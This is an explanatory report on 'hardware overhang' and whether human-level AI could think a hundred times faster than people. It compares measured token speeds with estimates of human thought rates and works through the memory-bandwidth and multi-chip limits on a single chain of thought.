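# Hardware Overhang and the Speed of AI Thought: Is a Hundredfold Speed-up Plausible?

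## What do "hardware overhang" and "a hundredfold speed-up" mean?

Hardware overhang is a situation in which the computers needed to run a powerful AI system are already plentiful when someone develops the software. AI forecasters use the term when they ask how abruptly the world would change once the first AI system matched human thinking. With an overhang, nobody would have to wait for new factories to build the computers.

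Some forecasters also expect that human-level AI could, within a few years, think about a hundred times faster than people do. At that pace, a year of human thinking would take less than four days. Part of the gain would come from chips designed only to run such systems, and part from software that gets more out of each chip. Whether the forecast is plausible is mostly an engineering question, but "overhang" and "a hundredfold" each have several meanings, and it is easy to switch between them in the middle of an argument.

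### The overhang

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a reference page by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, defines an overhang as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time developers have the software for one. If the owners of that hardware turn it over to AI, many more powerful systems will be running almost as soon as the first. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first system will be very expensive, and such systems will stay rare for a while.

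The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the idea. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how long a machine would take to get from human level to something far beyond it, and he looked for improvements that would come easily at that point, including more hardware. He reasoned that in the short run, computing power grows roughly in line with spending, so twice the budget buys twice the computers, which can run twice as many copies of the program. How many copies a given budget can add depends on how much computing power the first system needs. If it runs on a personal computer, a million dollars buys enough hardware for thousands of copies. If it needs a supercomputer, scaling it up costs far more.

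A slightly different idea was called "computing overhang". LessWrong, a discussion forum where much early writing on AI risk appeared, has an entry under that name which, judging by its examples, seems to date from the early 2010s. It describes a new algorithm suddenly making far better use of computers that people already own. Its example, from a 2010 report by science advisers to the US president, is a benchmark problem in production planning that became solvable about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. A factor of only about 1,000 came from better hardware, and the remaining 43,000 came from better algorithms. If something similar happened to human-level AI, a system might need only a small fraction of the hardware everyone had expected.

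Some early readers doubted that such a reserve would still be unused when an AI reached human level. Katja Grace led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, and in the comments under her summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), one reader objected that hardware is useful long before human level and can partly stand in for good software. On this view, a project that could cheaply buy more hardware would already have done so, and the easy gains would be gone by the time its system matched a human. Another commenter replied that abilities might arrive in a jump, so that earlier systems could not have used the extra resources, but conceded that someone would then have to explain the jump.

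The objection does real damage to the picture of a genius program that wakes up on a desktop machine. It does less to the definition that AI Impacts gives. Developers of current AI spend far more computation on training a system than on running one copy of it. A company that put every chip it owned into training would still own all those chips on the day the training ended, and they could run a large number of copies. An overhang of this kind needs no neglected hardware. (How large it would be, and at what price, is a matter of chip counts.)

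The word has since taken on other meanings. In one later sense, an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. This sense is about building a more capable system, whereas Bostrom was concerned with what happens after a human-level system exists. Another sense comes from the debate over pausing AI development. If developers stop training larger systems for some years while chips keep improving, they can use all the accumulated hardware at once when the pause ends, and capability may jump. People on both sides of that debate call the accumulated hardware, or sometimes the jump itself, an overhang.

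Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI strategy, reported in *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) that he had asked friends what the term meant and got several different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, a definition he considered useless. The reason given in the discussion under the post is that very little hardware would be enough with sufficiently good algorithms, so a claim about hardware means nothing unless it specifies how good the algorithms are. He suggested the definition about training runs as the official one, but his main advice was to define the term at each use or avoid it. One commenter pointed out that the definition he suggested had little to do with the setting in which Bostrom had used the term.

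This report uses "hardware overhang" as AI Impacts defined it, to mean a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives.

### More thinkers or faster ones

That definition covers the number of systems but not how fast they think. Bostrom was less careful about this distinction in his summing-up, where he wrote that an overhang means enough computing power may already be available "to run vast numbers of copies at great speed". His argument supports the claim about copies, but the claim about speed needs a separate argument. Elsewhere in the book, he clearly distinguishes the two.

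Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. By "much" he means something like multiple orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so a hundredfold speed-up, at two orders, only just qualifies. In his examples, a simulated human brain running at ten thousand times the biological pace would finish a book in seconds and a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of lesser intellects whose combined performance far exceeds anything that exists now. It does best on problems that split into parts which different members can solve and check separately, while a fast mind has the advantage when a long series of steps must be done in order.

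Grace illustrated the difference in *Superintelligence 5* (2014), her notes on an earlier chapter, with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one of them alone, depending on how much their luck varied and whether they found a clever way to divide the search. She concluded that a fast system can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do, but that a group can't always match a fast system, because groups need work that can be divided and lose time communicating. She considered one possible exception, that groups bring together people who know different things, but thought a single fast system could also try different approaches in turn.

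Speed is valuable partly because some results are less useful when they arrive late. Sandberg (2018) observed, in a discussion of faster computing, that a diagnosis is more useful if it comes before the disease turns serious. A weather forecast that takes years to calculate is useless, and adding a second computer that produces another forecast just as late doesn't help.

Most discussion of human-level AI now concerns language models, whose speed is naturally measured in tokens, the units of text they read and write. A token is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. To produce one, the computer takes the text so far and carries out the arithmetic of the model's layers in order, using a very large set of stored numbers called weights. One complete run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it ordinarily yields the next token. The computer must add this token to the text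 before it can begin the next pass, because each token depends on those before it.

This work is done mostly by accelerators, which are chips designed for a narrow class of computations such as those of neural networks. One chip, or several linked together, can serve many people at once. Suppose a machine gives each of 100 users 50 tokens per second. It handles their requests together as a batch, so each reading of the weights from memory serves all 100 users. Each forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and gives every user one more token. The time from the start of a pass to its result is called its latency. The machine's throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second across all requests, is 5,000. Its serial speed, the number of tokens per second in one chain of thought, is 50.

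Suppose one user sets a problem that takes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, and the answer takes ten minutes. If the owner buys 99 more machines of the same kind, total throughput rises to 500,000 tokens per second and the system can serve 10,000 users, but the answer to that problem still takes ten minutes.

A hardware overhang is a stock of machines like those 99. By itself, it allows more copies to run at the same speed as the first. It could also make each copy faster if several machines could share the work of a single chain of thought. Bostrom allowed for this, saying that extra processors raise speed to the degree that a program's work can be split among them. He expected that simulated brains could be split readily, and many AI programs in part. How far a language model can be split is a technical question that can't be answered from the number of chips in the world.

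A hundredfold speed-up in thought does not follow from the speed of the components either. Bostrom observed that neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles per second. That gap of seven orders of magnitude is far larger than a factor of a hundred, but a chip at that speed goes through 40 million cycles in the 20 milliseconds that one token takes in the example. The comparison with neurons therefore shows that electronic components have a great deal of room for speed, but not how much faster thought could be.

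### A hundred times what?

The same book contains an earlier version of the forecast that specialised chips will bring a hundredfold gain, and it shows how easily speed, cost and power use can be confused. Bostrom suggested that customised microprocessors might give a one-off performance boost of "one or two orders of magnitude". In an endnote, he bases this on two pieces of work. Markram argued in 2006 that replacing general-purpose processors with configurable circuits could speed up simulations of neural networks by up to two orders of magnitude. Wehner and colleagues found in 2008 that custom chips for climate models would cut the cost by a factor of 24 to 34 and the power requirement by about two orders of magnitude.

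The note contains two factors of about a hundred. One is a saving in electricity, and the other is an upper figure for the speed-up of a different kind of program. Both studies also used general-purpose processors as their baseline. AI developers have since moved to accelerators, so today's machines already include some of the gain Bostrom expected, and that part can't be counted again.

The machine with 100 users shows what each kind of hundredfold improvement would do for the person waiting for an answer.

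| What improves a hundredfold | The machine afterwards | Time for 30,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | 5,000 tokens per second in one chain of thought | 6 seconds |
| Throughput, by serving more users | 10,000 users at 50 tokens per second each | 10 minutes |
| Energy per token | The same output for a hundredth of the electricity | 10 minutes |
| Cost per token | The same output for a hundredth of the money | 10 minutes |

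Only the first row is a speed-up in the forecast's sense. The others may matter more to the economy. An owner who pays a hundredth as much per token can run a hundred copies for the old price of one, and together they can do a great deal of divisible work, though each copy still works at the old pace. Engineers can also trade some of these quantities against each other, for instance by serving fewer users on a machine so that each gets an answer sooner. To interpret a claim that a new chip is "a hundred times better", one therefore needs to know which quantity its maker measured and how the others changed.

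A "hundredfold speed-up" can be measured from human speed or from the speed of today's AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI already thinks ten times faster than a person. Reaching a hundred times human speed would then require only a further tenfold speed-up. A hundredfold speed-up over today's AI would mean a thousand times human speed, which is a much stronger claim. The human rate is hard to estimate because people do not think in tokens.

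A small language model usually produces tokens faster than a large one on the same hardware, so a very high serial speed may come from a system well short of human ability. The forecast is about AI that matches people, so a fair test has to hold ability at that level while the speed goes up. In the rest of this report, "a hundredfold speed-up" means a hundred times the pace of human thought, in a single chain of thought, by a system that thinks at least as well as a person. The term does not cover gains in throughput, energy or cost.

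## How fast does AI think now, compared with people?

Testing the hundredfold forecast requires an estimate of how fast people think, in the same unit used for machines. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), an essay forecasting the abilities of language models in 2030, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words per minute. At four tokens for every three words, a ratio he took from OpenAI, that is about 500 tokens per minute, or 8.3 per second.

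### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In April 2023, Steinhardt and a colleague measured the same rate for machines. They had OpenAI's models count upwards from one, stopped them after 100 to 1,900 tokens, and recorded the time. They then fitted a straight line to the results to separate the initial delay from the time per token. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at that point, produced 493 tokens per minute, almost exactly the human rate. The weaker GPT-3.5 produced 1,641.

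They also timed a family of small open models on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. The largest, with 12 billion weights, ran at 1,801 tokens per minute. The smallest, with 70 million, ran at 31,809, which on this measure is more than sixty times as fast as a person, but it could hardly write a sensible paragraph.

Steinhardt's median guess for 2030 was five times human speed, with a 50% chance that the true figure would be between 0.5 and 20 times. He expected engineers to keep finding ways to run models faster, but he also expected models to grow, which would slow them down. After more than ten hours with the data, he was still very unsure which effect would be larger. He settled on five partly because he thought users would gain little from higher speeds.

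His higher figure, 125 times human speed, is for the same model on the same chips, run differently. Steinhardt argued that an operator who gives up a factor of *k* in throughput can raise serial speed by a factor of *k*². With *k* = 5, each chain of thought runs 25 times faster, which takes the model from 5 to 125 times human speed. The machines produce a fifth as many tokens in total, so each token costs five times as much. Whether real chips allow this trade depends on how far a model's arithmetic can be split among them, which the next section covers. He described such a system as a sped-up worker rather than a sped-up human, because he expected it to fail at some things people find easy and to master some they find hard.

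### Measured speeds in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial AI models, measures how many tokens per second each one produces. Its *GPT-6 Astra* puts that model, OpenAI's flagship from September, at 45 to 49 tokens per second in November 2026, depending on how much effort the user requested. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* puts Anthropic's rival model at 55 to 69. If a person thinks at 8.3 tokens per second, OpenAI's model is between five and six times as fast as a person, and Anthropic's is about seven or eight times as fast.

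Both models have since had successors. In mid-November, the leaders on Artificial Analysis' main scale of ability were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The speeds given here are therefore a couple of months behind the leading models. They are also the speeds of ordinary commercial services, which don't always run on GPUs, since some suppliers, such as Google, have their own accelerators.

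Other models are faster. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports 108.6 tokens per second for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 13 times the human rate. A companion article, *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, reports 204 tokens per second for a mid-tier model, which is about 24 times the human rate.

None of these numbers is exact. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Artificial Analysis measured 80 tokens per second at the highest effort, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, gives 52.8. Different definitions of speed can contribute to such gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* starts timing only when the first piece of the answer arrives, whereas the company's newer definition divides all the tokens by the total request time, including the initial wait. Even if the figures were off by 50 per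 cent either way, the flagships would still be between a few times and about twenty times as fast as Steinhardt's figure for a human.

Steinhardt's median for 2030 works out to about 42 tokens per second, so the flagships passed it roughly four years early. GPT-6 Astra is nearly six times as fast as GPT-4 was in April 2023, and far more capable. If serial speed kept growing at that pace, a flagship would reach 830 tokens per second, a hundred times Steinhardt's figure for human thought, in about six more years. This projection is weak because it rests on two points measured by different methods, and suppliers' incentives changed between them.

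There is little reason for a chatbot to write much faster than people read. But a growing share of the work now goes to agents, programs in which a model plans, acts, checks the result and tries again. Each call to the model has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) describes the competition over speed that followed. In February, Anthropic began selling a fast mode with 2.5 times as many tokens per second at a higher price, and in March OpenAI offered one that was 1.5 times as fast. Steinhardt expected suppliers to trade cost for speed in this way, but so far they have offered only a small part of the 25-fold gain he thought possible.

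### Which human rate?

The figure of 380 words per minute comes from work by Korba, who found that people think in flashes of a few words rather than in complete sentences. It includes only the words in those flashes. Expanding each flash into the full sentence it stands for raises the rate to about 4,200 words per minute, or 93 tokens per second.

Steinhardt preferred the lower figure because it is close to several other measures of human speed. Skilled readers read about 300 words per minute, and people can follow sped-up speech at about 400. Ordinary talking is slower, at around 160. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because reading and listening speeds measure how fast people take in someone else's words, and people need not think at the same speed.

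The higher figure is defensible because a language model that reasons in text has to write out, more or less in full, what a person may think in an instant. If both go through the same steps of an argument, the person covers the equivalent of 93 tokens per second and GPT-6 Astra fewer than 50. But nobody produces 4,200 words of usable argument in a minute, and employers pay for the usable argument. A third baseline therefore starts from output. A fast typist writes about one word, or 1.3 tokens, per second.

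The highest of these baselines is seventy times the lowest. The table applies all three to a typical commercial speed of 50 tokens per second and to two speeds from specialised chips, which a later section examines.

| Serial speed | Against thought in full sentences (93 tokens per second) | Against thought in flashes (8.3 tokens per second) | Against quick typing (1.3 tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
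| 50 tokens per second | half as fast | 6 times | 38 times |
| 750 tokens per second | 8 times | 90 times | 560 times |
| 17,000 tokens per second | 180 times | 2,000 times | 13,000 times |

A hundredfold speed-up would require 9,300 tokens per second on the first baseline, 830 on the second and about 130 on the third. Gemini 3.5 Flash already exceeds the third figure, so a hundredfold speed-up over typists has arrived, at least for models a step below the best. Equally correct measurements show that the flagships are still slower than people when the baseline is fully spelled-out thought.

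Converting words to tokens adds a smaller uncertainty. Steinhardt suspected that the ratio might be closer to two tokens per word than to the four tokens per three words he used, which would raise his estimate of the human rate from 8.3 to about 12.7 tokens per second.

Models also do not need rest. A person who does six hours of intensive work a day, five days a week, works 30 of the week's 168 hours. A model can run for all 168, which gives it another factor of 5.6 in calendar time. This lets it finish long projects sooner but does not make it think faster, so it should not count in the comparison of speeds.

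### What the token rate leaves out

Even with an agreed human rate, tokens per second would be an imperfect measure of thinking. Steinhardt pointed out that the comparison is unfair in both directions. His human is only thinking, while the model is also writing, and some of what it writes, such as code or an argument with references, would take a person much longer to write. Models also use more words than people to express the same thought. He thought training could remove much of the padding, but he was not sure models could ever be as concise as people who think in flashes.

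Since he wrote, developers have turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Users often see little of this text, but they have to wait while the model writes it. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 200 seconds to reach the first word of its answer at its highest effort setting and three seconds at its lowest.

Suppose someone asks for an answer of 500 words. GPT-6 Astra writes about 34 words per second, so the answer itself takes 15 seconds. A quick typist needs more than eight minutes, and the model seems to be over thirty times as fast. Add the 200 seconds of reasoning, and the model's total rises to about three and a half minutes, which makes it only 2.3 times as fast as the typist. (The typist would presumably want some time to think as well, and how much depends on the question.)

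Over a whole test suite, the time a model takes depends more on how many tokens it writes than on how fast it writes them. Artificial Analysis gives each model a set of tasks in office work, programming and science, scores the results on a single index, and calculates the time per task by dividing the tokens per task by the model's speed. GPT-6 Astra scored 43 at low effort and took 3.1 minutes per task, while at maximum effort it scored 57 and took 19.2 minutes, though its serial speed was nearly the same at both settings. The middle of its five settings, called "high", scored 55 in 8 minutes, so the last two points took about 11 minutes more per task.

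A model with a higher serial speed can still take longer to finish a task. Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort wrote 80 tokens per second, compared with 45 for GPT-6 Astra, but it took longer per task because it wrote far more. Artificial Analysis put its time at 24.7 minutes per task. It also scored lower than GPT-6 Astra.

For a time, each new model used more tokens than the last. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 50 per cent more than Opus 4.1 on the same tests (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Opus 4.6 used twice as many as Opus 4.5, roughly 58 million for the full suite, and GPT-5.2 used 130 million, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. If the two comparisons can be chained, Anthropic's top model tripled its output per task in about half a year, and at an unchanged serial speed it would have taken three times as long. The extra tokens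 improved the answers, but they can cancel out gains in speed as fast as engineers make them.

The trend can also reverse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's newest flagship used 22 per cent fewer tokens than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work and scored 6.2 points higher. Using that many fewer tokens shortens the work as much as a 28 per cent rise in serial speed would. The test is OpenAI's own, but a drop in token use is plausible because customers pay by the token and so have good reason to prefer a terser model.

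### Gigahertz and neurons

Bostrom compared neurons with microprocessors. A modern version compares connections in the brain, which fire 1 to 100 times per second, with a GPU, which runs at about a billion clock cycles per second. The GPU's rate is at least ten million times higher, and people have taken this to mean that AI thinks, or soon will think, many orders of magnitude faster than humans.

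Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) argues against that inference. A GPU completes nothing useful in one clock cycle. Fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 cycles, and multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a language model, takes thousands. A model has to do a couple of hundred of these multiplications in a row for each token. Erdil therefore estimated that a large model running efficiently could not produce more than about 50 tokens per second in one chain (the next section explains the physics). Nearly three years later, GPT-6 Astra's speed of 45 to 49 tokens per second is close to that figure, although the Gemini models show that it was not a hard limit.

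Several readers of the post defended the comparison. One argued that it treats both sides alike, since a neuron's firing interval isn't the time a useful thought takes either. Erdil agreed, but saw this as another reason to drop the comparison. That seems right, because the ratio of two numbers unrelated to the speed of thought isn't informative about it.

A better reply was that Erdil's own estimate of 50 tokens per second already shows a large lead. At that speed a model writes about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 per hour, which is easily a hundred times what an average programmer writes. Erdil did not deny that AI could be faster than people at such things. He had estimated that 50 tokens are about 20 words, while a quick typist writes one word per second. But that is a factor of twenty, not ten million, and it ignores quality. If raw output speed were the test, he said, a pocket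 calculator would think faster than GPT-4. Designers can make almost any model faster by giving it fewer layers, but its answers get worse. GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, yet GPT-4 was the one that made progress on a hard problem.

Erdil's preferred measure was the amount of arithmetic. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as an Nvidia H100 GPU. A forward pass of a large model at that time took between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations, so hardware that matched the brain's arithmetic could in principle produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. By that standard, he saw no meaningful sense in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people. A reader replied that the estimate counts what goes on inside the brain, and that a program might reach the same conclusions with much less arithmetic. Another problem for this report is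 that operations per second measure throughput, not serial speed.

The defenders had a stronger argument when they treated the gigahertz figure as a sign of what engineers might build one day. One of them, who works on chips for running AI models, proposed a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for every weight, so that no circuit has to wait its turn. He calculated that it could run about a million times faster than the brain. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much of this circuitry as an H100 contains. Erdil replied that a larger machine, with 10¹⁵ such circuits, would cover about two square kilometres, and that light would take so long to cross it that the machine could run at only about 300,000 cycles per second. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip, and that each group of chips would need to pass its results only to the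 next layer.

Neither of them settled the question, but the engineer conceded that he did not expect anyone to build the machine, because the same silicon earns far more when many users share it at lower speeds. This concession matters more than the geometry. The ratio of clock speeds doesn't provide the date or the price needed to forecast the next few years.

### Timing whole tasks

One of Erdil's readers suggested a way around the problem of quality. Speed can be compared only on tasks that both AI and people can do, and the fairest comparison uses the harder of those tasks. By that test, he judged that the models of 2024 were one to two orders of magnitude faster than people on the limited range of tasks the models could do.

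A machine may not be faster than people when it first reaches human level. Erdil argued that in 1997 a chess program on an ordinary PC could match the best humans only if it had orders of magnitude more time for each move. Deep Blue, which was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, needed a supercomputer to play that well at tournament speed. Another participant doubted the claim about PCs, arguing that their small memories would have filled up long before the program could benefit from the extra time. If Erdil is right, machines matched the best human players before becoming faster than them. Reasoning models could follow the same pattern because they also give better answers when they search for longer, so the first system to match a leading scientist might do so by generating text for days.

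OpenAI has published times for one kind of work, operating a computer through its screen. In simulations based on the OSWorld 2.0 test, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 72.6 per cent of tasks and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The company also told customers that Astra could do many time-consuming errands faster than they could.

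That may well be true, but it is far short of a hundredfold lead. GPT-6 Astra would be a hundred times as fast as a person on these tasks only if the person needed about 67 hours for each, which is hard to believe for a test of computer use. A large lead is more plausible on the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index. At low effort the model spends 3.1 minutes on each, so a hundredfold lead would require a person to take a little over five hours, as some professional assignments do. At maximum effort, where the model performs best, the person would need 32 hours. To measure the actual ratio, someone would have to give experts and the model the same tasks and compare their times on those that both complete to the same standard.

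## What limits the speed of a single chain of thought?

A model running at 830 tokens per second, a hundred times Steinhardt's human rate, has 1.2 milliseconds for each forward pass, compared with 20 milliseconds at 50 tokens per second. Whether a machine can finish a pass in that time depends on what work the pass requires and how much of that work it can do in parallel.

### Making one token

The model represents the latest token as a list of numbers (often 8,000 to 16,000 in large models) and sends the list through its layers in order. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which processes the result. Most of the work in both blocks is multiplying the list by matrices, which are large tables of weights. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four of these multiplications in a layer of the usual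 design, two in each block, and each must wait for the previous one to finish. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, so each token takes 320 multiplications one after another.

The weights normally sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor. The chip has to read them again for every pass because its on-chip memory is far too small to hold them. An Nvidia H100 GPU can read 3.35 terabytes per second from its HBM, a rate called its memory bandwidth. If each weight takes up one byte, 70 billion weights take up 70 gigabytes, and reading them takes 21 milliseconds.

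The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 140 billion operations, and the chip can do almost 2,000 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers. Since the chip can read and calculate at the same time, the whole pass takes about 21 milliseconds, and the model writes at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic units are idle for more than 99 per cent of the pass.

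Attention adds to the data that each pass must read. It needs intermediate results for every earlier token, which the system stores in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. In Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 164 kilobytes per token at one byte per number. After 1,500 tokens that is a quarter of a gigabyte, which hardly matters beside 70 gigabytes of weights. After 100,000 tokens it is 16 gigabytes, and each pass takes nearly a quarter longer. A long chain of thought therefore slows down as it grows. Some newer designs compress the cache. DeepSeek-V3, for example, needs only about 60 kilobytes per token, although it has almost ten times as many weights.

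### Why batching does not help

An owner can put the idle arithmetic units to work by adding users, because one reading of the weights serves the whole batch. *How fast can an LLM go?*, an online calculation for a model of this size, works through the case of 64 users on two H100s. Reading the weights and 64 KV caches takes 12.75 milliseconds, so each user gets 78 tokens per second and the machine produces about 5,000. A single user with both chips to himself would get 96. Batching has multiplied the throughput by 52 and made each chain of thought nearly a fifth slower. (These are theoretical limits, and most real systems reach 20 to 50 per cent of them.)

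At a batch size of about 295, arithmetic on an H100 takes as long as reading the weights. Beyond that, adding users slows everyone down without lowering the cost per token.

The slowdown can be larger in practice. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran two models on eight H200 GPUs, a later version of the H100 with faster memory. They found that each token took more than 3.5 times as long in a batch of 256 requests as with a single request. One of the models was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for any given token. Such a model is fast for a single user because the chips can skip most of the weights. In a large batch, different requests need different weights, so the chips read nearly all of them.

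According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), operators of interactive services usually aim for 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens per second. They could go faster by serving fewer people at once, so commercial speeds understate what the hardware can do for a single chain of thought.

### One token on many chips

Even a lone user with an H100 gets only 48 tokens per second from Llama 3 70B. Splitting each matrix across eight chips lets them read the weights in an eighth of the time. But each chip then has only a partial result, so before the next multiplication can begin, the chips have to perform an all-reduce, which means adding up their partial results and sharing the sum.

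Erdil's paper gives a simple formula for the total. In this example, reading takes 21/*N* milliseconds if *N* chips share the work. When the matrices are cut along both dimensions, each sum involves only about √*N* chips, and the message has to pass around that group twice. At one microsecond per step, each exchange takes 2(√*N* − 1) microseconds, and each token requires 320 exchanges.

| H100 chips | Reading the weights | Exchanging messages | Serial speed |
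|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 0 ms | 48 tokens per second |
| 4 | 5.2 ms | 0.6 ms | 170 tokens per second |
| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 310 tokens per second |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 210 tokens per second |

The model runs fastest on 16 chips, about six and a half times as fast as on one. Using 64 chips costs four times as much and is slower, so even an owner who doesn't care about money would choose 16. A better arrangement of the messages would reduce the slowdown for large groups.

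That estimate is optimistic. Erdil's more detailed version includes about four microseconds for starting each calculation, a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds for each exchange, and longer delays between machines than within one. With these delays, the same model's maximum speed falls to 152 tokens per second, on 24 H100s. The maximum is 132 for the previous generation, the A100, and 105 for the V100 before it. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017 and the H100 in 2022, so about five years of better GPUs raised the maximum by 45 per cent.

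### Steinhardt's k² rule

Steinhardt reached a much more optimistic result in 2022. He asked how fast a forward pass could be with unlimited GPUs, provided they stayed reasonably busy.

Let *C* be the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second, and *R* the number it can do in the time it takes to read one number from memory. Suppose each chip applies a square block of the matrix, *R* numbers on each side, to a batch of *R* requests. Ignoring constant factors, the chip reads *R*² numbers and does *R*³ operations. The operations take *R*³/*C* seconds. Reading one number takes *R*/*C* seconds, so reading *R*² of them also takes *R*³/*C* seconds. With a smaller block, the arithmetic units would be idle part of the time, and with a larger one the multiplication would take longer. If the owner is to use all of the peak arithmetic rate (full utilisation), *L* multiplications in a row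 therefore take at least *L R*³/*C* seconds.

The size of the matrix does not appear in the formula because a wider model's extra blocks go to extra chips, and all the chips work at once. If the network between the machines is slower than the memory, the network's bandwidth determines *R* instead.

If the owner now cuts the height and width of each block, and the batch, by a factor of *k*, each chip does *k*³ times fewer operations but reads only *k*² times less data. Reading becomes the slower part, so the multiplication takes 1/*k*² of the original time, and utilisation falls to 1/*k*. With *k* = 5, the multiplication runs 25 times faster but needs 25 times as many chips, which together serve a fifth as many requests at once.

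The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second and read about 2 terabytes per second. For this chip, Steinhardt's formula gives 0.7 microseconds per matrix multiplication if memory is the limit, and 1.2 microseconds if a fast network is the limit. He allowed for imperfect utilisation and a latency of about 1.5 microseconds, which raised the total to 4 or 5 microseconds. He counted two multiplications in a row per layer, or 160 for a model such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, which would therefore complete a pass in about 0.7 milliseconds. That is 1,400 tokens per second, or about 170 times his figure for human thought, without using the *k*² trade.

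However, it takes many chips. Steinhardt put the number at 512 to 2,048 for a single copy of a large model. If the owner starts from that range and sets *k* to 5, the copy occupies at least 12,800 GPUs. In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, he gave a more careful estimate of the gain from spreading a model across machines. The scheme calls for 576 GPUs on 72 machines for GPT-3, and he estimated that the model would run about 30 times as fast as on one machine, because overhead would remove more than half of the ideal gain.

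The same formula implies that a newer chip can be slower at full utilisation. Since *R* is the arithmetic rate, *C*, divided by the bandwidth, *M*, the time *R*³/*C* equals *C*²/*M*³. This time can increase when a chip's arithmetic improves more than its memory bandwidth, because the chip then needs a larger block to stay busy. By Steinhardt's numbers, the time is about twelve times longer for the H100 than for the later version of the A100. He seems to have counted 8-bit operations for the H100 and 16-bit ones for the A100, and with 16-bit operations for both, the factor is about three. The H100 doesn't have to run at full utilisation, though, and at equal cost it is still the faster of the two.

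### Twenty milliseconds or 0.7?

Erdil's earlier estimate, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, was 20 milliseconds per pass, nearly thirty times Steinhardt's figure. Both were writing about the A100. Erdil assumed 200 multiplications and Steinhardt 160, which explains little of the gap. Almost all of it comes from the time for one multiplication, which Erdil put at 100 microseconds and Steinhardt at 4 or 5.

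Erdil took his number from measurements. On an A100, even the smallest multiplication took 4.5 microseconds, because the chip needs time to start the program and fetch the first data. Multiplications came close to the peak arithmetic rate only when they were large enough to make this fixed delay negligible, and those took about 100 microseconds each. Two hundred of them, run one after another, take about 20 milliseconds.

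Steinhardt cut the work into much smaller pieces. At the chip's peak rate, the arithmetic in one piece would take 1.2 microseconds, but the multiplication lasts 4.5 microseconds, so the chip is calculating for about a quarter of the time. He considered that acceptable. Erdil's estimate is for a GPU that works near its peak, so we can infer little from it about how fast a pass could be with more idle time.

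The two estimates contradict each other less than they seem to, but both have the same weakness: they allow little or no time for communication between chips. Erdil's 4.5 microseconds is the minimum for a multiplication on one chip, with no messages to other chips. Steinhardt's total is about the same, although his scheme involves hundreds of chips that have to exchange results after each step.

Experience since then falls between them. In 2024, the fastest supplier using Nvidia chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second, or 6.7 milliseconds per token. Erdil suspected that even this speed required a software technique, covered in a later section, that produces more than one token in some passes.

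### Is 125 times human speed possible?

Steinhardt's higher forecast for 2030 was 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens per second. That allows 0.96 milliseconds per pass, or up to 6 microseconds for each of 160 multiplications done one after another. He estimated that each multiplication has 1 to 2 microseconds of latency that extra hardware cannot remove, so a pass takes at least 0.16 to 0.32 milliseconds. On these assumptions, the limit would be roughly 3,000 to 6,000 tokens per second, well above the forecast.

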